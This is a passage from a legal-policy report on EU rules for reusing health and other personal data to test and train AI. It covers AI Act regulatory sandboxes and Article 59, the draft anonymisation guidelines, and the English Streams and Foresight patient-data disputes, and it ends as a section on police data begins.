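The estimates combine BISG with answers from the roughly 6% of US members who have voluntarily stated their race or ethnicity. Encryption protects these labels but does not make them more accurate, so the proxy problems described above remain.

LinkedIn also adds noise to the voluntary answers by randomly changing some of them. With six categories, an answer stays the same with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5), where ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 2, about 60% of answers stay unchanged. Analysts know this rate exactly, so they can correct for it on average, which they cannot do for a proxy whose accuracy they don't know. The noise again means they need a larger sample.

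*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a way to measure bias in hiring using applicants' real group labels. Each label is split into two random-looking numbers that add up to the original, so a label of 1 might become 7,204 and −7,203. The company using the hiring software gets one number and a trusted third party gets the other. Together they calculate the results for each group without either side seeing anyone's label. But applicants supply the labels voluntarily, so the results will be skewed if members of a minority are less willing to take part.

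Encrypted computation would let the hospital use real ethnicity data safely, but it would not remove the need for those data. It would help the hospital meet Article 4a's conditions on security and restricted access. It might also make involving an outside auditor easier, because someone who holds only a meaningless number has arguably not received the data. No court has decided this yet.

### What the draft anonymisation guidelines change

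Article 4a requires organisations to consider anonymised data, and the data protection authorities are revising their view of what counts as anonymised. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comment until 30 October and remain a draft. Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody could single out a person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something specific about that person from it. Data that fail any of these three tests need further analysis. The hospital's test file would very probably fail, because emergency records are so detailed.

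Anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so a hospital needs an exception from the ban on using sensitive data before it can anonymise ethnicity or health records. In the draft, the EDPB presumes that the original exception carries over only if anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes. Checking a model for bias is a different purpose from treating patients, so the hospital may need Article 4a to anonymise its records, just as it may to generate synthetic ones.

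Sending coded records to an auditor does not solve the problem either. The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, but when a contractor works on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB looks at whether the hospital can identify the people in the records. An independent research institute that sets its own aims is judged by whether it can identify them itself. Encryption alone does not make data anonymous, because it is designed to be reversible.

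Synthetic data and trained models can also leak personal information. Skilled analysis of them may reveal something about a person in the source data, or that the person was in it. The more faithfully a generator reproduces a group as small as the hospital's 50 minority patients, the more useful it is for measuring bias, but the more likely it is to reveal members of the group.

The guidelines are less strict about results. A finding that the model misses 18% of serious cases among minority patients lets a reader estimate the risk for a new patient, but that does not make the finding personal data. The EDPB suggests comparing what someone could infer with and without a given person's record. If the inference is the same, it comes from the population rather than that person. Results for small groups can fail this test. If the hospital reported that the model had missed all three minority patients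 over 80, anyone who knew one of them would learn that the model had missed that patient.

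## What may developers do with existing data in a supervised sandbox?

The hospital group could not use synthetic records to measure how often its triage model misses real minority patients, and a regulator might not accept that training the model on old records is compatible with the original purpose of providing care. A hospital in that position can apply to join an AI regulatory sandbox. Article 59 of the AI Act, the sandbox reuse rule, lets certain public-interest projects use personal data there even if the new purpose has little connection with the original one.

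### What a sandbox is and who runs it

*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament, traces the sandbox idea to the UK's 2016 rules for financial technology firms. Under the AI Act, a public authority and a provider agree on a written plan. The provider then develops, trains or tests an innovative AI system for a limited time while the authority supervises.

A sandbox can consist of advice, without a computer system. The authority tells companies what the law will require of their product and learns from them where the rules are unclear. ZEVEDI, a research network of universities in the German state of Hesse, followed a German trial run in 2025 and found that the companies mainly wanted advice (*Begleitforschung zum Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor*, 2026). Some sandboxes may also offer a place to run tests, but the AI Act does not say how much technical equipment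 they must provide.

Every member state must have at least one sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The EDPS may open one for EU institutions. If a project uses personal data, the authority running the sandbox must involve the data protection authority in supervising that use. Joining is voluntary. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the sandboxes are not limited to high-risk systems.

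AI sandboxes leave the GDPR in force, although some sandboxes in other fields offer temporary exemptions. France's CNIL avoids calling its own data protection sandbox "regulatory" because the word may suggest that the ordinary rules are suspended. Participants do get some protection from fines. Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, a provider that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches in the sandbox. Nor can it be fined under the GDPR if the data protection authority actively supervised the project and advised on compliance. The provider remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

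### The five areas and ten conditions

Only some projects in a sandbox can use Article 59. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 59* requires that the system be developed to safeguard a substantial public interest in at least one of five areas:

- public safety and public health, including diagnosis, treatment and the improvement of health care systems
- the environment, including pollution, biodiversity and climate change
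- energy sustainability
- the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks
- the efficiency and quality of public administration and public services

The developer can be a public body or a private company. The original collection must have been lawful, so a sandbox cannot rescue data that somebody obtained illegally. The developer may use the data solely to develop, train and test the system, and must meet all ten conditions:

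| Concern | Condition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | (a) | Build the system for a substantial public interest in one of the five areas |
| Necessity | (b) | Need the data to meet a requirement for high-risk systems that anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data cannot effectively meet |
| Containment | (d) | Keep the data in a separate, protected environment under its own control, open only to authorised people |
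| Containment | (e) | Share the original data only as data protection law allows, and share no personal data created in the sandbox outside it |
| Containment | (g) | Secure the data, and delete them when participation or the retention period ends |
| Effect on individuals | (c) | Watch for high risks to people's rights, and be able to reduce them quickly or stop the processing |
| Effect on individuals | (f) | Make sure the processing leads to no measures or decisions affecting the people concerned, and leaves their data protection rights intact |
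| Records | (h) | Keep logs of the processing while it takes part, unless another law provides otherwise |
| Records | (i) | Keep a detailed account of the training, testing and validation, with the test results |
| Records | (j) | Have a short summary of the project published on the authority's website |

Police forces need a specific EU or national law as well, under Article 59(2).

### What Article 59 adds to the GDPR

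The European Commission's *Recital 140* makes explicit that Article 59 is one of the laws that replace the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The hospital therefore does not have to argue that software development is closely linked to treating chest pain, or that patients could have expected it. This helps most when the new use is least related to the original purpose. For example, a transport agency that wants to train a crash-warning system on old insurance claims would probably fail the compatibility test but could qualify under Article 59.

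Recital 140 also refers to Article 9(2)(g), the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. This suggests that the sandbox reuse rule can lift the ban on using health data as well as allow reuse for a new purpose. Article 59 never mentions sensitive data, and a recital cannot create an exception that the article lacks. But the first area of public interest listed in the article includes disease detection and treatment, which developers could hardly work on without health data. The hospital therefore has a good case that Article 59 includes the exception.

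It is less clear whether Article 59 also supplies a legal basis under Article 6(1). Recital 140 uses the words "legal basis" but does not cite Article 6(1). The hospital would be safer naming its own legal basis, such as its public task. In its comments on the Commission's draft rules for sandboxes, the EDPS (2026) asked for a recital stating that sandbox projects still need a valid legal basis. It noted that Article 59 applies only to systems developed in the public interest, while a sandbox may admit many others.

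All other GDPR duties still apply, including telling former patients about the new purpose before reusing their data. For a hospital with several hundred thousand old records, writing to every former patient may be a bigger obstacle than any of the ten conditions.

Under Article 59(3), if a national law allows a cancer registry to be used only for the purposes listed in that law, Article 59 does not override it. A project in a sandbox can still rely on ordinary grounds for reuse. A hospital that passes the compatibility test and has an exception for health data does not need Article 59 or its ten conditions, and may join the sandbox just for the advice.

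### When are the data necessary?

Condition (b) is probably the hardest to interpret. It refers to the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Other systems do not have to meet these requirements, so their developers can join a sandbox but can hardly use Article 59 there. For example, a hospital app that guides visitors to the right waiting room might improve a public service, but it would fail condition (b).

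Testing the triage model fits condition (b) well, because Article 10 requires an examination for bias and synthetic data would not reveal the miss rates. Training is harder to justify. On a strict reading, the hospital would have to show that each group of records fills a gap that would otherwise put it in breach. That reading can't be taken too far, since Article 59 expressly permits training. On a generous reading, nearly any useful record is necessary, because accuracy is a requirement and an accurate triage model needs real patients' records. That reading would leave condition (b) with little effect. A sensible middle course is to start with a sample, measure how much accuracy improves as the hospital adds records, and stop when the gain becomes negligible.

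Article 59 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk requirements will not bind a stand-alone triage system until December 2027. Someone could object that a developer cannot need data to comply with duties that do not yet apply, but this seems weak because sandboxes are meant for systems not yet on the market. Accepting the objection would also make Article 59 useless for its first 16 months.

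### No decisions about the people in the data

Condition (f) lets the hospital develop its model but not use it in patient care. The hospital may run the model on last year's records and count the errors. It may also run the model on new arrivals, provided nurses never see the ratings and treat everyone as usual. Once a nurse moves someone up or down the queue because of a rating, the processing has affected that person, and Article 59 no longer covers it.

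If the model flags a patient whose old test results suggest an illness that the doctors missed, calling that patient back would be a measure affecting them. The condition's wording does not distinguish helpful measures from harmful ones, yet a hospital could hardly defend ignoring the warning. It should agree with the authority in advance, in the sandbox plan, how a doctor may review such a case and on what other legal ground, such as vital interests under the GDPR.

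Under Recital 140, Article 59 does not authorise fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts.

### Would the hospital's triage model qualify?

The model is high-risk, and it fits the first area because better triage improves health care. The hospital group would still have to win a place in the sandbox. Under the Commission's draft rules, a system already on the market or in use is eligible only if it is due for a substantial modification. The authority would also consider how mature the proposal is and what regulators could learn from it. ZEVEDI recommends that sandboxes choose legal problems that matter to other companies and that an ordinary law firm could not easily resolve.

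The sandbox could be especially useful for the bias check. Detecting an 8-point gap in miss rates takes about 290 serious cases in each ethnic group, and the hospital has 50 from the minority. If six hospital groups of the same size pooled their records, they would have about 300 minority cases. But the other five would be disclosing health data, and condition (e) leaves sharing of the original data to ordinary data protection law. Each would therefore need its own legal ground for sending records to the sandbox. Article 59 may not provide one, because they are not developing the model.

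The hospital might prefer to collect ethnicity data under Article 4a, which covers bias detection inside or outside a sandbox. Article 59 covers general training and testing as well as bias detection, but it applies only to data already collected for another purpose.

### What happens when the model leaves

The hospital must delete the sandbox data when its participation ends or the retention period runs out, whichever comes first. As with Article 4a, the hospital keeps its original care records, so deletion burdens an outside supplier more. If a nurse reports a year later that the model underrates older patients, the hospital can look for the cause in its own records, but the supplier has to request data again and find a new legal ground for using them.

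If someone could extract a patient's details from the trained model, the model itself would arguably contain personal data created in the sandbox, and conditions (e) and (g) would seem to prevent the hospital from taking it out. The hospital should therefore test for memorised records before the project ends and keep the results with its other documentation. The same conditions prevent the hospital from taking out the model's ratings of individual patients.

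The hospital must keep the account of its training and testing in the system's technical documentation, which remains after the project, but condition (h) requires it to keep the access logs only while it participates in the sandbox. If a patient learns of the project from the published summary and complains the following year, the record of who opened the files may no longer exist. The GDPR's general duty to demonstrate compliance gives the hospital a reason to keep the logs longer.

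When the hospital leaves the sandbox, it can ask for written proof of what it did there, and the authority prepares an exit report. Authorities should take both into account in the hospital's favour when they assess the finished system, but the system must still pass the checks required of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), finishing a sandbox project creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act and doesn't give permission to sell or use it. From the system's first day in the emergency department, every rating concerns a real patient, and the hospital needs ordinary grounds under the GDPR for that use.

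### Which sandboxes exist?

The AI Act originally required national sandboxes to be running by 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The delay reflects how few countries were ready. According to a count that Marcelin cites, only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. Five other countries were building theirs, four had announced plans to, and 16 had not announced any. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish AI agency used the experience to publish guidance on complying with the Act.

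The German trial shows why a developer should settle access to data before entering a sandbox. Two medical device companies spent about five months in a simulated sandbox run by the Federal Network Agency, the federal data protection commissioner and the Hessian digital ministry. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it was sure it could lawfully use, so no technical testing took place. The trial suggests that a sandbox tends not to solve a data problem by itself, but it is not evidence that Article 59 fails, because it took place before that rule began to apply. ZEVEDI advises authorities selecting projects to check that suitable data are available.

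No published account describes a project that has relied on Article 59. The article has applied for only four months, and Spain admitted the first systems to its sandbox before it applied.

Common rules for running the sandboxes are also late. The Commission must adopt an implementing act, a regulation that fills in the details of a law. It published a draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*. Marcelin reported in April that the Commission had still not adopted one, leaving member states to design their sandboxes alone, and warns that providers might pick the country with the least strict supervision. Under the draft, an authority would have three months to answer an application, and could suspend a project that broke its plan or created serious risks that nobody could reduce.

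The draft would give a data protection authority little information at the start, because the sandbox plan only has to indicate whether the system involves personal data and whether the authority needs to take part. The EDPS recommended that the plan also set out which categories of data the developer may use, how it will process them and with what safeguards. Under that recommendation, the triage project's plan would state that the hospital will use coded emergency records from three named years and keep ethnicity in a separate file, rather than only that the project involves personal data.

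### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Act already required data protection authorities to be involved in sandbox projects that use personal data. The amended Article 57(10), printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces "national" authorities with "competent" ones. This small change is useful because a company's main GDPR supervisor may be in another country. A new paragraph also requires the Commission's implementing act to set rules for how these authorities take part and supervise. The December draft predates this requirement.

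The AI Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the largest AI models, open a sandbox at EU level. This sandbox can admit only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the general-purpose model behind them and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The first group excludes medical devices and other products under the EU's product safety laws. A hospital that trains its own triage model on patient records would therefore need a national sandbox.

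Sandboxes in general are gaining political support. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for them in a non-binding Council recommendation, which Divissenko (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026) sees as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the principles on 4 December (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The recommendation covers sandboxes that may suspend specific legal requirements, but it cannot itself suspend the GDPR.

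### Testing on real patients outside a sandbox

Under Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act, a developer can test a high-risk system in actual use before launch without joining a sandbox. The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must be able to have the system's predictions and decisions reversed or disregarded, to leave at any time, and to ask for their data to be deleted. These rules still apply to a product called a "beta version" if people are already using it.

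The main difference from Article 59 is that Article 61 requires consent. Participants must agree freely and in advance, after learning what the test involves, and the provider must document their consent. This consent covers taking part in the test, and the GDPR's requirements still apply. Articles 60 and 61 therefore regulate new tests with people and do not authorise developers to reuse existing records.

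The AI Omnibus extended Article 60 to more products, including medical devices, which matters if the triage software counts as one. But the consent rule causes a serious problem in an emergency department, because a patient with severe sepsis may be confused or unconscious. If only those well enough to read a form take part, the test will include few of the seriously ill patients whose cases the model might miss. The hospital would learn more from a silent trial in a sandbox, where nobody sees the model's ratings and Article 59 requires no consent. It could then run a test with consent to study how nurses respond to the ratings.

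### Norway's sick-leave project

Before the AI Act existed, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, ran an AI sandbox that offered advice but no exemptions. NAV, the national welfare agency, was one of the first participants, in 2021. NAV must arrange a meeting with a worker on long-term sick leave within 26 weeks unless the meeting is clearly unnecessary. It wanted a model to predict how long each absence would last, so that its advisers could better judge who needed a meeting.

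The authority found that NAV had a legal basis for using such a model to support its advisers, but was less certain that NAV had one for developing it. A prediction about someone now on sick leave is part of handling that person's case, whereas training the model requires the records of many people whose cases have closed and who gain nothing from it. A law that requires an agency to follow up sick workers therefore covers using the model more clearly than developing it.

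Article 59 is designed for this kind of gap, but it might not have helped NAV. The project would fit the fifth area, public services, but it would also have to be high-risk to satisfy condition (b). A tool that only helps schedule meetings is not clearly on the AI Act's high-risk list, which covers systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The advice was still useful because it showed NAV that it needed legislation, which better software security could not replace.

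### South Korea's street video

South Korea's scheme exempts companies from a privacy requirement. Developers there would ordinarily have to blur faces or otherwise disguise the identities of people filmed in the street by cars and delivery robots before using the video to train AI. Blurring can remove useful information, such as whether a pedestrian has seen the approaching car. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's data protection regulator, has let approved companies use the unblurred video to develop self-driving technology if they take extra security measures.

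A European carmaker would find it hard to get the same permission under Article 59, even though transport safety is one of the five areas. Article 59 applies to high-risk AI in cars only as far as the sector's own legislation has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. The AI Omnibus added Article 60a, which lets member states authorise road tests of cars with such AI outside a sandbox, but it does not give permission to reuse existing video. Software for managing road traffic is on the separate high-risk list, so Article 59 covers its developers more clearly than it covers carmakers.

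Bills put to the South Korean parliament in 2025 proposed an exception in the country's data protection law that would let an organisation reuse lawfully collected personal data to develop AI if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough, the project had a public or social benefit, the risk to people was low and the regulator approved. The first two tests resemble conditions (a) and (b) of Article 59. The proposal was broader than Article 59 because it had no closed list of areas and did not require the system to be high-risk. Far more would therefore depend on how strictly the regulator examined each application.

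## What happened when hospital records were used to test or train AI?

Two English projects show how well public-interest arguments for reusing patient records have worked in practice. In Streams, a London hospital trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million people, partly to test an app that detects kidney injury. In Foresight, university researchers trained a generative model on the records of about 57 million people. Neither project ran in a sandbox, and both disputes were mainly about whether the official justification covered the work.

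### Streams: testing an app on 1.6 million people's records

Streams was a phone app that alerted clinicians when a patient's blood results suggested acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors can often treat if they notice it in time. The version used on the wards applied a standard NHS formula rather than a trained model, so the case is mostly about testing medical software, though the partners also planned AI research.

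The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals, signed an agreement with Google in September 2015. It sent the first records in October and kept a live feed running until September 2017, according to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). The records covered people who had attended its hospitals or had blood tests processed in its laboratories over the previous five years. They listed admissions, discharges, test orders and results, and some included notes typed by clinicians. The trust had not pseudonymised the records, so they identified the patients. Nobody asked the patients for consent, and none of those in the later court claim knew about the transfer at the time.

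DeepMind designed the app with made-up data, then used real records to test whether it was safe and effective. Google told the court that these tests involved 200 to 300 patients. The claimant's lawyer argued that they involved all 1.6 million people whose records DeepMind held, and the judges did not need to settle the point. If Google was right, the tests used the records of fewer than one in 5,000 of them.

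The agreement also let Google and DeepMind use the data for more than patient care, including to develop their own capabilities for future commercial work. In October 2015 they asked an NHS ethics committee to approve a machine-learning project to predict kidney injury and other deterioration. The committee approved it, but the companies said in evidence that they did not pursue the wider project behind the application.

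### Why the regulator rejected "direct care"

The trust justified the transfer as direct care. In England, patients give implied consent for the professionals treating them to share their records, so a kidney specialist can read a patient's emergency notes without asking. If testing Streams was part of caring for the 1.6 million patients, the trust needed no further permission under the law of confidentiality.

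The UK regulator, the ICO, rejected this argument on 3 July 2017. In its letter to the trust, it reasoned that someone who had visited the emergency department once in five years would not expect an outside company to receive their file to test a new app. The trust had also failed to show that the tests needed so many records. The ICO's press release, reprinted in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017), adds that the trust had not adequately told patients about the test. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) lists breaches of at least four requirements of the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied before the GDPR.

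The trust had a reasonable argument for using so many patients' records. A live alert service needs the past blood results of anyone who might be admitted tomorrow, because a doctor can only tell that kidney function has dropped by comparing new results with old ones. But a safety test does not need everyone's history, since the testers can choose their patients. The ICO's objection was therefore strongest for the period before the trust began using Streams on its wards in February 2017.

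The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, SecurityWeek reported, but did not. Instead the trust promised to establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect confidentiality, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The ICO put no requirements on DeepMind, because the trust was the data controller. DeepMind publicly accepted that it had made mistakes.

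In May 2018 the audit, by a firm of solicitors, reached a different conclusion from the ICO. It found that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing and running Streams could count as part of direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of confidential patient information, did not accept that the testing could count as direct care.

The trust could have avoided most of this argument by applying under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which provides a lawful way to share confidential patient information without consent in specific circumstances. It would have had to explain, before any data moved, why it needed 1.6 million identifiable records. The trust stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November 2019 and had stopped using it altogether by the end of January 2023.

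### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, who was treated extensively at the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. His first claim, for breach of data protection law, ended after the Supreme Court blocked a similar mass claim in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021. His second was for the tort of misuse of private information. A claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the court then weighs that expectation against the defendant's interests. Prismall sought compensation only for patients' loss of control over their records.

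A representative claim of this kind requires everyone in the group to have the "same interest". Both sides agreed that each of the 1.6 million people therefore needed a realistic prospect of winning, so the judges had to examine the weakest claim anyone in the group could have. The High Court imagined a person who had visited a hospital once about nothing sensitive, whose record contained little or no information about the condition, and who had not been upset by the transfer. This person had also already made the information public, for example by posting online that they had gone to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learned it was only bruised and come home with a painkiller.

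The High Court decided that such a person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, and struck out the whole claim in May 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. It reasoned that the tort has a threshold of seriousness, and that whether a claimant meets it depends on individual facts that a claim on behalf of 1.6 million people has to leave out.

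The judges did not approve the transfer. They said that patients will normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their medical notes, and that publishing one detail does not remove that expectation for the rest. They also found it unattractive that Google relied on press interviews by two patients, including Prismall, who had spoken about his liver transplant in support of organ donation. They did not decide how far direct care extends. Both sides accepted that individual patients might still win claims if they were within the time limit.

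But few people would pay for a lawsuit over the transfer of a routine blood test. Barristers writing in 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) expect the ruling to end representative claims in this area of law. That would leave patients in similar cases relying largely on the regulator, which in 2017 imposed no requirements on the company that received the data.

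### Foresight: a model trained on England's health records

Foresight uses a patient's past diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions to predict the next event in their medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a sentence. The researchers compare its predictions with what actually happened. An earlier version used records from two NHS trusts, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre that supported the work. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that a team from University College London and King's College London started with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for the national version.

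The training data covered about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023 and contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, or about 175 events per person. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* justifies using the whole population by saying that smaller datasets often overlook minority groups and rare diseases. The arithmetic supports this for rare diseases, since one that affects one person in 100,000 would appear in about 570 of the 57 million histories but in only about 10 of a random million. The argument is weaker for common conditions such as heart attacks, which a much smaller sample would cover well.

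The researchers worked on coded records inside NHS England's own secure environment, and the trained model stayed there too. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. The project therefore had much stronger technical protection than Streams, where identifiable records went to an outside company.

### The COVID-19 justification

Some of the records came from a national collection of family doctors' (GPs') records that the NHS began in 2020 to deal with the pandemic. The minutes in NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) describe these data as being for COVID-19 purposes only. The researchers had access through a wider programme on COVID-19 and other health conditions, run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK. Members of the public took part in the centre's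 own process for approving projects.

NHS England presented Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". This is a weak link to the pandemic, since almost any study of recent health records describes people who lived through it. The same NHS England page also lists expanding the model beyond COVID-19 research as a future aim. The model may well have been useful for pandemic research, but predicting illness in general is a different purpose from responding to a virus.

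There was a fair case that the project was scientific research, since university staff ran it and it met several of the six factors that the EDPB uses in the EU. But the research presumption does not override narrower limits in the terms under which an organisation obtained the data, and the GP data was collected under such a limit.

### The doctors' objections and the pause

The researchers announced the national model on 7 May 2025. Within weeks, a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) objected that it had not known that GP data were being used. GPs had a direct interest because they are controllers of their patients' records. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO.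 The BMA's David Wrigley said it was unclear whether the sharing had followed the correct process. NHS England replied that the data were secure, but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) also record that it had barred new projects under the programme's data-sharing agreement. A week later, its advisory group examined the last eight waiting projects and did not support four of them, mostly because COVID-19 was not central enough. One of the four, a study of statin and anticoagulant prescriptions among stroke survivors before and during the pandemic, had a clearer link to COVID-19 than Foresight did. The advisers did not rule on Foresight, but it would probably have struggled to meet the same standard.

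The campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO in July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that NHS England's independent advisers never reviewed the project before it began, and that officials could not extend a pandemic permission to a general AI model. It also points out that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history in the coded records. The complaint is partisan and sometimes overstates its case, for example by saying the advisers rejected most of the eight waiting projects. But its main point about purpose matches the advisers' approach.

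The group accepts that Foresight remained under NHS England's control and that the researchers could have done the project safely by following the agreed process. It also criticises them for not assessing whether the model had memorised personal details, which would matter most if a hospital wanted to install the model on its own computers.

The pause was meant to last as long as the review, but NHS England's page still described the project as paused in a copy stored in July 2026. NHS England updated its advisers again in a confidential session in August 2025, according to its *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025). The following month, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, as ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records. Neither body appears to have published a conclusion on the legal question.

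In November 2025 the government was planning a formal direction to let researchers use the GP data for work unrelated to COVID-19, according to MediFormatica's *joint GP IT committee*, a digest of health technology news. The direction's title refers to "consented research", so it seems to be aimed at people who have agreed to take part in studies, and would not obviously cover a model trained on the whole population.

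### The European Health Data Space

EU law provides for AI development in advance. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) Regulation covers patients' access to their own records and "secondary use", meaning reuse for purposes such as research, policy and statistics. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* lists training, testing and evaluating algorithms among the permitted purposes. Article 53, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), places this work under scientific research related to health or care. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices, and aim to benefit people such as patients. Commercial companies can apply for access to the data. Article 54 bans uses such as advertising and making harmful decisions about people based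 on their data.

A developer applies for a permit to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must set up. The body checks that the purpose is allowed, that the developer needs the data it requests, and that the safeguards are good enough. It normally has three months to decide. A permit lasts no more than ten years and can be extended once. If the body approves, hospitals and other data holders must supply the records, whereas Article 59 of the AI Act gives developers no right to obtain data.

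The body provides anonymised data unless the developer shows that it needs pseudonymised records. The developer works in a secure environment and can download only non-personal data, so a trained model that had memorised patients' details could not lawfully be taken out. Extracting personal data can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing. If they discover something important about one patient's health, the hospital or other data holder can tell the patient or their doctor under national rules.

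The regulation provides an exception to the GDPR's ban on using health data, but a developer still needs its own legal basis. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later opt back in. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, and a country may let public bodies override it for certain important public purposes. SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health service's IT agency, tells citizens that reuse happens "with their consent". This is misleading, because nobody asks for their consent and the data are available unless they object.

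The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. Those for genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow in 2031. Until the rules apply, the hospital group has to rely on the GDPR, the AI Act and national law.

Streams would have been a much easier case under this system. Testing software in a medical device is a permitted purpose, so the trust would have had no reason to describe it as care. An access body would have asked why a test on a few hundred patients required 1.6 million files, and DeepMind would have seen coded records in a secure environment. Once the wards were using the app, its live feed would have counted as care and fallen outside the permit. But the regulation adds a route for sharing data and probably does not close the existing ones, so a hospital that signed a private agreement with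 a company, as the Royal Free did, could still make the same mistakes under the GDPR.

The regulation would have removed the central problem in the Foresight dispute, because a permit for health research need not concern COVID-19. Each permit also covers a stated purpose, so a single agreement could not have expanded unnoticed to include a national AI model. Patients could have opted out, whereas medConfidential says NHS England did not apply the national opt-out to the pandemic data. But the regulation would not have met all of the doctors' concerns. The access body decides on each application, so GPs would have had less say over their patients' records than they expected in 2025. That body would also have had to decide whether a project to predict common illnesses needed all 57 million patient histories.

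### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy acted sooner, with a general law on AI (Law 132/2025) that has been in force since 10 October 2025. Article 8 declares certain health research to be of significant public interest, following the wording of Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Article 8 covers the processing of personal data for research and experimentation to create AI systems for purposes such as preventing, diagnosing and treating disease, developing medicines and making medical devices, where this is necessary to build and use databases and base models.

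The law benefits only public bodies, private non-profit organisations, Italy's recognised research hospitals, and private health-sector companies that work with one of them on a research project. A company training a triage model by itself would need another legal ground, but one working with our hospital group could use Article 8 if the project was genuine research.

These organisations may reuse health data without asking patients for new consent, as long as they have removed direct identifiers such as names. They can keep identifiers only if knowing who the patients are is unavoidable or necessary to protect the patients' health. They must still inform patients, but can do so with a general notice on their website. This avoids writing to every former patient, but few former patients are likely to read the notice. Article 8 also allows the organisations to anonymise the data or use it to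 produce synthetic records.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, receives details of each project, including its security measures and its assessment of the risks to patients. The project may start after 30 days unless the Garante blocks it, so a weak project could go ahead because nobody had time to examine it. The Garante can still inspect or stop projects later and impose fines, and the health services agency must consult it before issuing guidelines on anonymisation and synthetic data.

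Article 8 might not have prevented the dispute over Streams. If it had applied, it would have barred the transfer as the trust carried it out, because the records identified patients and the trust could hardly have shown that this was unavoidable for all 1.6 million. The regulator would also have received the plan a month before the first transfer. But the released app used a fixed formula, so it may not have counted as an AI system, and the trust would then still have argued that the transfer was for direct care.

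Foresight fits the Italian law much better. Universities ran it, the records had no direct identifiers, and the aim was to build a base model for health care. Under such a law, the ICO would have known about the project beforehand, and a website notice would have met the duty to inform patients. The project would probably have been lawful even though GPs had supplied the data for COVID-19 work. That would not have resolved the GPs' complaint that their patients' records had gone beyond the purpose they were given for. Italy's approach could still face a legal challenge on this point, because Article 9(2)(g) requires a law to be proportionate and to include specific safeguards. A court might doubt that a website notice and 30 days' warning to the regulator are enough for a dataset covering nearly a whole population.

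## May police forces use their files to test and train AI?

Few people in police files had as much choice as the patients in the Streams and Foresight disputes, who had at least gone to a doctor for their own benefit. Officers photograph people after arrest whether or not they agree, and record victims and witnesses because a crime happened to or near them. Some of the people photographed are never charged, and others are acquitted.

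Most of the arguments that worked for the hospital group are weaker for police forces. A patient might expect a hospital to check its tools, but someone photographed on suspicion of trespass is unlikely to expect their photo to help a police force choose software. Consent also means little when the person asking for it can make an arrest.

### The Law Enforcement Directive

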